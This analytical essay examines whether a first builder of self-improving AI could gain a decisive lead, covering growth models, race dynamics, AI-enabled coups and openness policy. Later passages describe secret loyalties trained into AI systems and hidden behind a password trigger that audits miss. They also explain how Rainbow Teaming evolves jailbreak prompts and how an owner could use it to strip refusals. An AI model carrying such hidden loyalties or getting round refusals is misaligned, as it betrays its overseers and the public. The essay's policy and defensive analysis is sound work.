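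The first builder's lead would be hard to keep if everybody knew how to build the same system. Clune describes several ways to reward a program for generating useful training environments, then says he has other ideas that he can't share because his group is still investigating them. Academics often hold back unfinished work, and the delay seldom matters much, but a company that thought it was close to general AI would have a much stronger reason to keep its methods secret.

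### How large would the lead have to be?

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of such a lead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines machine intelligence passing the human level and then reaching a "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Later a single system becomes as capable as all of human civilisation, and then far more capable. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the reading group, he calls the transition from human level to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

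These speeds matter because the leading project has to finish before the next one catches up. If the transition takes a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader has superintelligence to itself for months and could stop anyone else from building it. If the transition takes thirty years, dozens of projects may go through it at the same time. However, a blog summary of Bostrom's chapter, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes his view that the leader may well gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast", because growth should accelerate after the crossover.

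Grace pointed out that before the crossover, most improvements come from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. A project that relies on other people's discoveries can't easily get far ahead of them. An AI-GA of the kind Clune planned in 2019 would rely on them less, since it would start from very little and find its own components. The self-improving agents of 2026 are closer to what Grace describes, because their makers often get the underlying language models from other companies.

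In Grace's discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised the more basic objection that the world is very big. If a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would be like a team with a trillion dollars, which he noted is still smaller than the world's militaries. At 10,000 times, it would have a modest fraction of world output. He also thought a firm that grew that rich was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to conquer anyone.

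Another commenter replied that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world to dominate it. It may only have to overcome the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than others create it. This is a fair point, but the project would need an AI that is unusually good at war or theft, and Christiano expected governments to have prepared for that by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

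Christiano made an exception for surprise. If the world suddenly discovered that one scarce resource mattered more than all others, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might find itself with 90 percent. He thought this was unlikely, especially if people communicated clearly about what was coming. The jump Clune describes would be this kind of surprise. If Clune is right about it, Christiano's reasoning implies that an AI-GA is more likely than most AI projects to produce a decisive lead, though Clune himself expected signs of progress before the jump.

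In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that even without a sudden jump in technology, a leading project could lengthen its lead by keeping its inventions instead of selling them, for as long as its money lasted. He is answering an objection he had often heard, that such jumps are very rare and one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. On that view, AI should spread as the Industrial Revolution did, through trade and stolen technology, while coalitions form against whoever gets ahead. Whether a project could realistically keep its inventions to itself depends on how expensive it is to stay ahead without customers.

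### A toy model of a lead

These arguments turn on whether a lead grows or shrinks by itself, and a small model makes the condition visible. Let A be a project's capability, which starts at 1 and grows like this:

dA/dt = k·A^(1+x)

Here t is time in years and k is the project's basic research speed, set at 1 a year. The number x sums up a contest between two forces. More capable AI does more of the research, which pushes x up. The easy ideas run out, which pushes it down. Dividing both sides by A gives the rate of growth in proportion to what the project already has:

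(dA/dt)/A = k·A^x

If x is above zero, a more capable project grows faster in percentage terms than a less capable one. If x is zero, both grow at the same percentage rate. If x is below zero, the more capable project grows more slowly, because it has already found ideas that the other still has to find.

The table shows the leader's capability divided by the rival's, with time counted from the leader's start.

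| Rival | x = 0.5 | x = 0 | x = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months behind, on the day it starts | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Three months behind, after 1 year | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| Three months behind, after 1.9 years | about 12 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| No delay but half the research speed, after 1.5 years | 6.25 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The late starter follows the same path as the leader and stays three months behind, but the effect of that delay on capability changes over time. When x is 0.5, growth is so fast by the end of the second year that the leader has a capability of 400 while the late starter has about 33. When x is −0.5, the head start matters less every month.

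Having more computing power is closer to having a higher k than to starting earlier. A rival with half the research speed falls behind in all three columns, and the sign of x determines only whether the gap has a limit. At x = −0.5, the leader's ratio rises slowly towards 4 and never passes it. At x = 0, it doubles about every 17 months for as long as both continue. At x = 0.5, the leader pulls away almost at once. A rich builder would therefore keep some advantage even if ideas quickly got harder to find, but that advantage would be bounded. Twice the computing power would usually give less than twice the research speed, because research also needs people and data.

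The figure of 12 calls for some caution because, at x = 0.5, the formula gives the leader infinite capability after exactly two years, which no real project will reach. The lead is only 1.56 after one year, and nearly all of its growth comes in the last few months before the two-year point. The model is not suitable for predicting dates.

### What the toy model leaves out

The model's most important omission is copying, since each project learns only from itself. Real researchers read one another's papers, change jobs, and study rival products by using them. If a follower can copy an idea with less work than it took to discover, the follower's progress speeds up as the gap widens, because there is more to copy. Theft is a more abrupt form of copying, and a follower who stole the leader's model at 1.9 years would go from 33 to 400 in an afternoon.

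Physical limits would slow the leader first. Some improvements have a ceiling. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study led by an economist at the AI evaluation group METR, shows how such ceilings lead to short "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes, and AI can reduce the resources needed for only one. As that process becomes more efficient, the other accounts for nearly all the resources used, and further improvements hardly matter. A leader in a spurt might look unbeatable for a year, then stall while others reach the same limit.

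They also give an extreme example in which better algorithms are useless without more computers. Write C for capability, A for the quality of the algorithms and T for the computing power used in training:

C = min(A, T)·T

Better algorithms help while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the project gets more hardware. Under these assumptions, a brilliant small team with a fixed number of processors would soon stop improving, and a company with ten times as many could overtake it with no better ideas. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress so far has mostly helped at large scale, which gives this example some support. But that may only be because researchers had growing amounts of computing power and looked for algorithms to suit it.

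Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more processors, which make better AI. In the toy model, this would raise the leader's k every year. But so far, AI companies have paid for most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. A rival that investors believe in can therefore keep buying processors even while it earns less.

The model also leaves out states. A government could seize the leader's data centres, subsidise a national rival, block chip exports or refuse planning permission. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company whose advantage depends on data centres is easier to restrain than a group with a secret algorithm on a laptop, because data centres are large and visible.

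### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

The outcome of the toy model depends on x, and Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate something very close to it. They measure algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, and ask how much a 1 percent improvement in efficiency changes the pace of further improvement. Such an improvement has a direct effect, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this effect has been well below 1 percent, so those industries need ever more researchers just to keep growing steadily. There is also an indirect effect, because better algorithms make better AI, which then helps with the research.

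If the two effects add up to less than 1 percent, growth slows down unless somebody keeps adding people or computers. At exactly 1 percent growth stays constant, and above that it accelerates by itself, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The total corresponds to 1 + x in the toy model, so growth accelerates exactly when x is above zero.

Even fully automating research wouldn't guarantee the first builder a lasting advantage. If each discovery makes the next one much harder, an automated laboratory could slow down just as a human one does. That is a reason to doubt the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

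To get a number, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three terms that has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

For the first term, they take an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and assume that research effort has tripled too, which makes the return 1. They put the last term at about 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. The middle term must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI researchers at least 15 percent more productive.

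They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, before the survey and before studies had shown that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, whereas reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly ninefold gain. On these figures, x is below zero and a head start should be shrinking.

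The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from people judging their own work. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing.

The assumption about algorithms matters even more. They also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold a year. If that figure replaces the tripling and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7, below the 9 percent from Anthropic's survey. This would reverse the conclusion and mean that research is already accelerating by itself. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI has reported that the share of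 its research computing power spent on AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. So nobody outside the laboratories, and perhaps nobody inside them, can say with much confidence whether x is above or below zero.

The laboratories' other figures mostly suggest faster research, but none of them measures x. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more lines don't necessarily make a program better. Anthropic also compared decisions made by its AI and its human researchers during research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, against 50 percent for models from 2025. This comparison is closer to what matters, because people were expected to keep the job of choosing what to try next. However, current models still often fail on harder debugging problems.

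Forecasts vary as much as the data. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor. The two predictions are compatible because an AI could build its successor without human help and still take at least as long as people would have.

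Even a real acceleration in AI progress might not give the first builder power over anyone. Cunningham and colleagues think it would most likely come first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, games and mathematics. A company might be far ahead at making AI training cheaper without being any better at running an army or winning an election. Hacking is a worrying exception, because a program can check immediately whether an attack has worked.

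Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best closed models on average. If x is at or below zero, a three-month lead gives little advantage. But the comparison covers only models that companies have released, and a company with a decisive system would have good reason not to release it. Models can also do well on standard tests but worse on unfamiliar work.

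### The race itself

People may race for a decisive lead if they believe one is available, even if it isn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race affects safety. It assumes that the first AI will be extremely powerful, so it shows what follows if competitors believe this, but isn't evidence that they are right.

Each of n teams has some capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

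Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each win is worth s·e more to it than a loss. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε of extra risk. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, this gives s = 1, and there is no disaster. With five teams it gives s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Halving the enmity among those five lowers the chance to 20 percent. If μ is close to 0, so that skill hardly matters and recklessness decides the race, the teams take no precautions.

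Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. In their two-team example, the risk is zero when neither team knows either team's capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and about 42 percent when each knows both. Knowing that it has a close rival gives a team a reason to cut corners.

In the "Racing to the Precipice" model, the teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities resemble Clune's scientist, who can't tell which experiment will work. That ignorance would make a race between AI-GA builders safer than one between teams that know exactly how they compare. Two other features of the method would make the race more dangerous. Small teams can enter easily, which raises n, the number of teams. And if ruthless competition between simulated creatures really is a quicker route to general AI, as Clune feared some people would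 believe, then taking risks greatly improves a team's chance of winning, which is what a low μ means.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows, because too much caution would tempt the second team to cut its own safety and try to overtake. With a large enough lead, the leader can be completely safe. A company with ten times the processors of its nearest rival would have time to test its AI properly, but it would also have nobody to restrain it afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce the danger, which makes sense for accidents. But they count any AI that works as a success for its builder and don't consider what the builder does with it, so their model can't show whether a merged project would be safer for everybody else.

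### From a short lead to lasting control

The usual historical comparison for a decisive lead is the Manhattan Project. One participant in Grace's reading group suggested that the United States might have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities as soon as it had atomic bombs. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army and industry to Germany. Grace argued that even if the United States could have done it, no small group inside the project could easily have done so, because the physicists had the knowledge but needed pilots, officers and a president.

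Anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can refuse to process orders. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI might remove this protection.

A head of state or a general could gradually replace staff with AI systems that obey only them, for respectable reasons such as cost, until a coup no longer depended on anyone else's consent. Someone who runs an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems. Military robots might then pass every security test and still act for the person who trained them. Or a few senior people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computer systems, until they had enough power to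 take the rest.

Only the last of these clearly depends on being ahead. A president whose robot soldiers were no better than any other country's could still use them against unarmed citizens. Building secret loyalties into an AI requires access to its training process, and a lead over rivals helps mainly because more customers would choose the corrupted product. A country can therefore lose its democracy to AI without any company or state having an advantage as large as the one Bostrom describes.

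A lead can matter without lasting. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid change might briefly give political elites much more power, which they could use to capture institutions. If a company or faction is far ahead for six months and uses that time to replace judges, generals and election officials, rivals may catch up with its technology, but by then technology may no longer determine who governs. The toy model can't show this because in it, any advantage ends when the capability gap closes.

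General AI that arrived overnight from an AI-GA would help a plotter, because very few people would know about it and nobody outside would have prepared. If the system were opaque, a secret loyalty would also be harder to find. But Clune doubts that builders could control the values of what an AI-GA produces, and a plotter would be foolish to give an army to an AI without being sure whom it will obey. The method looks more dangerous in a plotter's hands if researchers first solve the problem of control, which most of them are trying to do for good reasons.

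### Misuse by many and control by few

The warning that criminals could misuse AI widely seems to contradict the warning that a small group could use it to control everyone else. The first can come true only if AI is cheap and easy to get, and the second only if others don't have it. Someone who gives both warnings may seem to want to be right whatever happens.

The two dangers can exist at the same time because a criminal needs only an AI that is good enough for the job, while a would-be ruler needs one much better than the AI of everyone who might resist. In the toy model with x = 0.5, the leader has a capability of 400 after 1.9 years and a rival three months behind has 33. Suppose, for illustration, that a capability of 30 is enough to break into a hospital's network. If the rival lets anyone download its model, every extortion gang has an AI that can do this, while the leader's AI is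 still about 12 times as capable as the one available to the gangs, the hospitals and the police.

The dangers can also come one after another. Usually only those who could afford to develop a new capability have it at first, and then it gets cheaper. The worry is initially what its owner might do with it, and later what everyone else might do. Automated research is already partway through this change, since systems such as The AI Scientist are cheap to run.

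Malicious use could also lead to concentrated power. If cheap AI led to a series of serious attacks, the public might accept strict limits on who can use the next generation, which would leave the best systems with a few companies and governments. A group that wanted exclusive control could welcome such attacks, or at least benefit from them.

How serious each danger is depends partly on whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. If ideas get harder faster, followers stay close to the leader and misuse by many people is the more likely problem, apart from coups by people who already hold office. If research begins to accelerate by itself, weaker systems will still spread to criminals, but the best system will move further ahead of them.

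## What have advocates proposed about access and control, and do their projects follow it?

Advocates have mostly argued for publishing how their methods work, and Clune has also publicly endorsed a call for strict government control of the most powerful AI. Their research projects follow the first idea fairly closely. Support for government control is less evident in what Recursive, the company Clune co-founded, has said publicly about itself.

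The two ideas conflict because publishing a dangerous method could give criminals access to it, while keeping it secret leaves it with a few insiders, who might use it to control everyone else.

### Clune's case for publishing

In his 2019 paper, Clune explains why he promotes research that he considers more dangerous than the alternative. He believes that technology does more good than harm, though he admits that AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) could be an exception. He thinks society can prepare better for a danger it has heard of. He also doubts that people would leave AI-GAs alone if they turned out to be the fastest path to general AI, because he struggles to think of a powerful technology that humanity could have invented but didn't soon invent. If somebody will build one anyway, he would rather people started organising early.

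The argument from inevitability is weaker than it seems, because an inevitable technology can still arrive ten years sooner or later, and those years matter to anyone preparing a defence. Clune writes that tens of thousands of researchers were on the manual path and very few were working on AI-GAs, and he tells newcomers that this makes them less likely to be beaten to a discovery. With so few people working on AI-GAs, one persuasive paper could make them arrive sooner. Clune's paper was partly intended to do this, since he wrote that even a 1 to 5 percent chance of AI-GAs coming first would justify giving them a corresponding share of resources.

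The paper therefore both warns about the method and invites researchers to work on it, and the wish to let society prepare justifies only the warning. But the two would have been hard to separate, because readers won't take the warning seriously unless they believe the method could work, and an argument that it could work will attract people who want to try it. The paper also gave criminals in 2019 almost nothing to use, because it described a research programme that nobody had carried out.

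Clune doesn't say why people disagreed with his decision, but other writers have given reasons for keeping some research closed.

### When publishing helps attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether a published result will be more useful to attackers or to defenders. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and partly on whether people outside the scientific community would have discovered the result themselves.

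Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the company can write a patch and send it to every customer, while a hacker might well have found the flaw without help. Shevlane and Dafoe show that AI researchers took their ideas about publishing from computer security, and argue that nobody can assume the same balance in AI. Ecoffet and colleagues also borrowed from computer security in 2020, but added that its lessons might not carry over.

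Open-ended search could find a hole in a banking program, which the bank can close. It could also find a lie that most people believe or a molecule that poisons them, and nobody can patch human judgement or the human body. The same algorithm might find all three, so its makers can't decide whether to publish it by looking at only one use.

Whether attackers would discover a method on their own also depends on who they are. A government with its own laboratories would probably work out a promising method eventually, so publication saves it only a little time. A gang of extortionists does no research and would never have found the method, so it gains much more. Secrecy therefore works best against the least capable attackers, which is somewhat reassuring if the main fear is crime, but not if it is an arms race.

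Bostrom's main concern in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (2017) is competition. He considers openness about source code, science, capabilities, safety techniques and goals separately. In the short term, he expects more openness to be mostly good for society. In the longer term, he thinks openness about safety and goals is plausibly good both for people alive today and for future generations. But sharing code and scientific results could bring rivals closer together just as advanced AI arrives, making it more likely that no team could win while using a safety method that slowed it down. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives the same result when teams know one another's capabilities, because the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows.

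The strongest argument against secrecy is that it gives power to whoever keeps the secret. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, writes that safety researchers disagree about openness, and that many people justifiably fear concentrating the power to create general AI and choose its values. Her title comes from mathematics, where a set can be both closed and open. Applied to AI-GAs, a "clopen" policy might mean publishing the general idea, the known dangers and the safety methods, while restricting working code. That would preserve most of what Clune wanted from publication, but outsiders would have to rely on the code's owners to report honestly what it can do.

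### What each remedy covers

Besides publishing to inform people about a danger, Clune has supported several ways to reduce it. In 2019 he asked AI-GA researchers to do safety research themselves. In 2024 he signed the *Science* article, which has by far the longest list of remedies. A podcast's summary of his remarks in January 2025 also includes democratic coalitions, regulation of cutting-edge models and "global alignment protocols".

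The table judges each remedy by what it would require people to do.

| Remedy | Malicious use | Military use | Concentrated power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research by AI-GA researchers (2019) | No | No | No | Yes |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use (2024) | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Outside audits, whistleblower protection, monitoring of supercomputers (2024) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
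| Safety cases and legal liability (2024) | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Licences, access controls, strong security (2024) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Democratic coalitions and regulation (2025) | Too vague to tell | Too vague to tell | Too vague to tell | Too vague to tell |

The audits matter most for controlling owners. Bengio and colleagues say regulators should require leading developers to admit outside auditors from the start of a model's development. The auditors would work on site, see the model's internals, and could train it further to find out what someone else could turn it into. They would look for abilities such as breaking into computers, developing weapons or making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. Whistleblower protection would help an employee whose boss asked for a secret loyalty in the company's AI, which is one of the routes to a coup described above.

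A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence and falsifiable claims, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. The aviation and medical device industries already use them. Bengio and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof and to pay for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. That liability gives a company reason to vet its customers. It does less to restrain an owner who lawfully gains control over others, because it may be hard to identify a harm the owner should pay for.

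The article's proposals only partly address military use and concentrated power. It doesn't explain how they would bind an army that builds its own AI. Because the government would issue the licences, a president planning to rule without elections could refuse them to everyone except a friendly company. The article also asks for security strong enough to resist state hackers, which would protect the owner's exclusive control of the AI as well as keep out thieves.

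Sudden progress would also make AI-GAs harder to regulate. Bengio and colleagues want rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain abilities, which would suit the jump that Clune described in 2019. But they also want the closest scrutiny to fall on the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and they want to spare small, predictable models from bureaucracy. An AI-GA might be small until shortly before it became capable enough to matter. Regulators would have to check that a model is predictable as well as small before exempting it, since an open-ended search can be inexpensive without being predictable.

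### Who can use the code?

Several of the systems are free to download. The code for *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* and the Darwin Gödel Machine is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone, including a fraudster or an army, use the code for any purpose.

Sakana AI released the code for the second version of The AI Scientist on the condition that anyone who uses it to produce a scientific paper clearly discloses that they used AI. This matches the advocates' most specific warning about misuse, that automatically generated papers could overwhelm peer review.

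The rule will probably work on universities, which have reputations to protect and can be sued. It can't do much about someone who already lies to journals, and a licence does even less to stop a criminal, who is already breaking more serious laws.

In practice, the companies that rent out the underlying language models have controlled access to these systems, which leaves much of the policing of open-ended research to firms that didn't design it. Openly released models weaken that control, because no supplier can cut off a user who has downloaded one. *Frontis-MA1*, by a group outside the advocates' circle, describes a model built to do machine-learning engineering as a step towards self-improving AI. Its developers released the model along with the code to run and study it. They report that, in their own tests, it beats GPT-5.5 working with OpenAI's Codex coding tool on a standard set of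 engineering tasks with a fixed budget, though engineering skill is only part of research.

This lends some support to Clune's view that others would pursue the technology whatever he did. It also means that if Recursive kept its code secret, it would protect only whatever lead it had over the open versions.

### What Recursive says about itself

Recursive came out of secrecy in May 2026 with more than $650 million in funding and a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). It had fewer than 30 employees. Google's venture-capital arm, GV, led the funding with the American investor Greycroft, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part. According to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, the company is building an open-ended architecture that teaches AI to improve its own codebase. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which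 Clune helped to develop, does something similar, and anyone can download it.

Recursive says on the home page it published around its launch that its method will soon let it "revolutionize every scientific discipline". In two sentences on safety, it promises to prioritise safety and to make sure the system helps humanity flourish. The page doesn't say who owns the company, which uses it would refuse, or whether outsiders could inspect its work. These omissions are serious because the sciences include virology and the chemistry of poisons. However, a launch page is partly a recruitment advertisement, and a company can have strict rules in its contracts and board papers without publishing them there.

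Clune goes a little further in his 2026 essay, writing that Recursive will scale its safety efforts "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful, but he doesn't say who will decide what is needed. In the *Science* article he cites there, Bengio and colleagues ask for much firmer commitments. Until laws are ready, they want major AI companies to promise specific safety measures that they will take if their systems show specific dangerous abilities, and to let independent people examine those promises. Neither the home page nor the essay contains such a commitment, or mentions spending a third of the research budget on safety.

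The article calls for early promises because abilities can appear suddenly, and Clune believes this of self-improving AI more strongly than most people do. That reason applies even if a firm with fewer than 30 people isn't a "major" AI company and its early systems are unlikely to be dangerous. A small company could also write a short list of warning signs and responses with very little effort.

Most outsiders with a formal connection to the company have roles other than overseeing it. The Next Web (2026) lists eight founders, led by Richard Socher, and names Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, as an adviser. An adviser can object to a plan, but the title alone does not include the right to stop it. Investors may have that right, but they also profit if the company gets ahead.

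### Computing power and its owners

Amazon (2026) announced in July that Recursive would pay $410 million over several years to run its automated research system on Amazon's computers. The sum is nearly two-thirds of what Recursive had reported raising two months earlier. Socher said the deal would let Recursive work at a scale "very few teams in the world" could manage. He also said that the system could already outperform years of human work at making programs more efficient, and that as it ran by itself, "that advantage will compound".

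Socher was comparing the system with human engineers, and he presents its growing advantage over them as good news for customers and investors. But that is also an advantage over every rival who still depends on human engineers, so his sales pitch contains much of the first-mover argument that Clune never made.

Recursive's published results are narrower than its pitch. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports record results in training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up the basic programs that run on AI chips. The system proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. A computer can score all three tasks quickly, and Cunningham and colleagues expected research to speed up first on tasks like these. Success on them doesn't show that the system could invent a drug or a weapon.

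Socher's ambitions are far broader. In the conference talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) described a "Eureka machine" that would eventually make nearly all of humanity's future inventions. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* reports his view that once AI can fully improve itself, processing power will become the main tool for solving humanity's worst problems, and people will have to choose which disease to cure first.

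The owners of the machine would make that choice unless a law or the company's own rules gave it to someone else. They would also decide who could buy the inventions, and at what price. Socher considers how to allocate computing power one of the great questions of the future, so it is more surprising that the company's home page doesn't say who should decide this.

Recursive rents computers from Amazon, which gives outsiders some practical power over it. Amazon could presumably cut off a customer that broke its terms, and a government could ask Amazon for records of unusual activity more easily than it could search a secret laboratory. Bengio and colleagues propose monitoring supercomputers, which might work through cloud companies in this way, but a supplier has a commercial reason to keep a $410 million customer happy.

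Sakana AI has been more explicit about permitted uses, in the defence policy described above. It probably had to address the subject because it sells to the armed forces, and buyers, employees and journalists would ask about it. The policy leaves enforcement largely to the company and its customer, and both might want to loosen its limits in a war.

### Searching for weaknesses before attackers do

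The most distinctive proposal from Clune is to use open-ended search for defence, with methods such as Rainbow Teaming and Automated Capability Discovery.

Rainbow Teaming stores prompts in a grid, much as the picture-evolving program described earlier stores images. One side of the grid lists kinds of harm, such as fraud, and the other lists styles of attack, such as asking the model to play a role. The program alters a stored prompt and gives the new version to the model under test. Another model judges whether the answer is more harmful than the one the old prompt produced. If it is, the new prompt replaces the old one. Over many rounds, the grid fills with varied attacks.

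In the 2024 paper, these attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against every model tested. Models trained on the prompts became considerably harder to attack without losing general ability. NDTV calls this kind of testing far more rigorous than anything a human team could do alone. The testing is certainly faster, but people choose the two lists, and the search doesn't target any kind of harm they leave out.

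Automated Capability Discovery needs no such lists because one language model, acting as a scientist, keeps inventing tasks for another model or for itself. The tasks are meant to show where the tested model does surprisingly well or badly. In tests on several companies' models, the method produced thousands of distinct tasks, which the researchers grouped into dozens of strengths and weaknesses. People who checked the automatic scores mostly agreed with them.

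Both methods can help against a hostile user. Suppose a fraudster rents access to a company's model and tries to make it write convincing fake letters from a bank. If the company has already found and blocked the tricks that would have worked, the fraudster has to find a new one while the company watches for suspicious accounts. The protection is much weaker if the fraudster can download the model, because further training can remove its refusals.

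A hostile owner can use the same tools to do the opposite of what Clune intends. An owner who wants a model that hacks on command can run Rainbow Teaming to find the requests the model still refuses, then train it to comply. Automated Capability Discovery would show the owner which harmful skills the model already has. Neither method prevents this, because whoever runs the search decides what counts as a fault.

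An outside auditor could use these search methods to expose some of what a hostile owner had done. For example, the auditor might discover that a supposedly harmless model is very good at breaking into power stations. A deliberately hidden loyalty would be much harder to find. If it appears only after a password of eight random letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a search that tries a few thousand tasks will almost certainly miss it. The search also can't improve its guesses, because every wrong password produces the same innocent answer.

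The auditor would do better with access to the model's internals and training records, and the *Science* article calls for a law guaranteeing that access. Without such a law, the model's owner decides whether an auditor gets any access.
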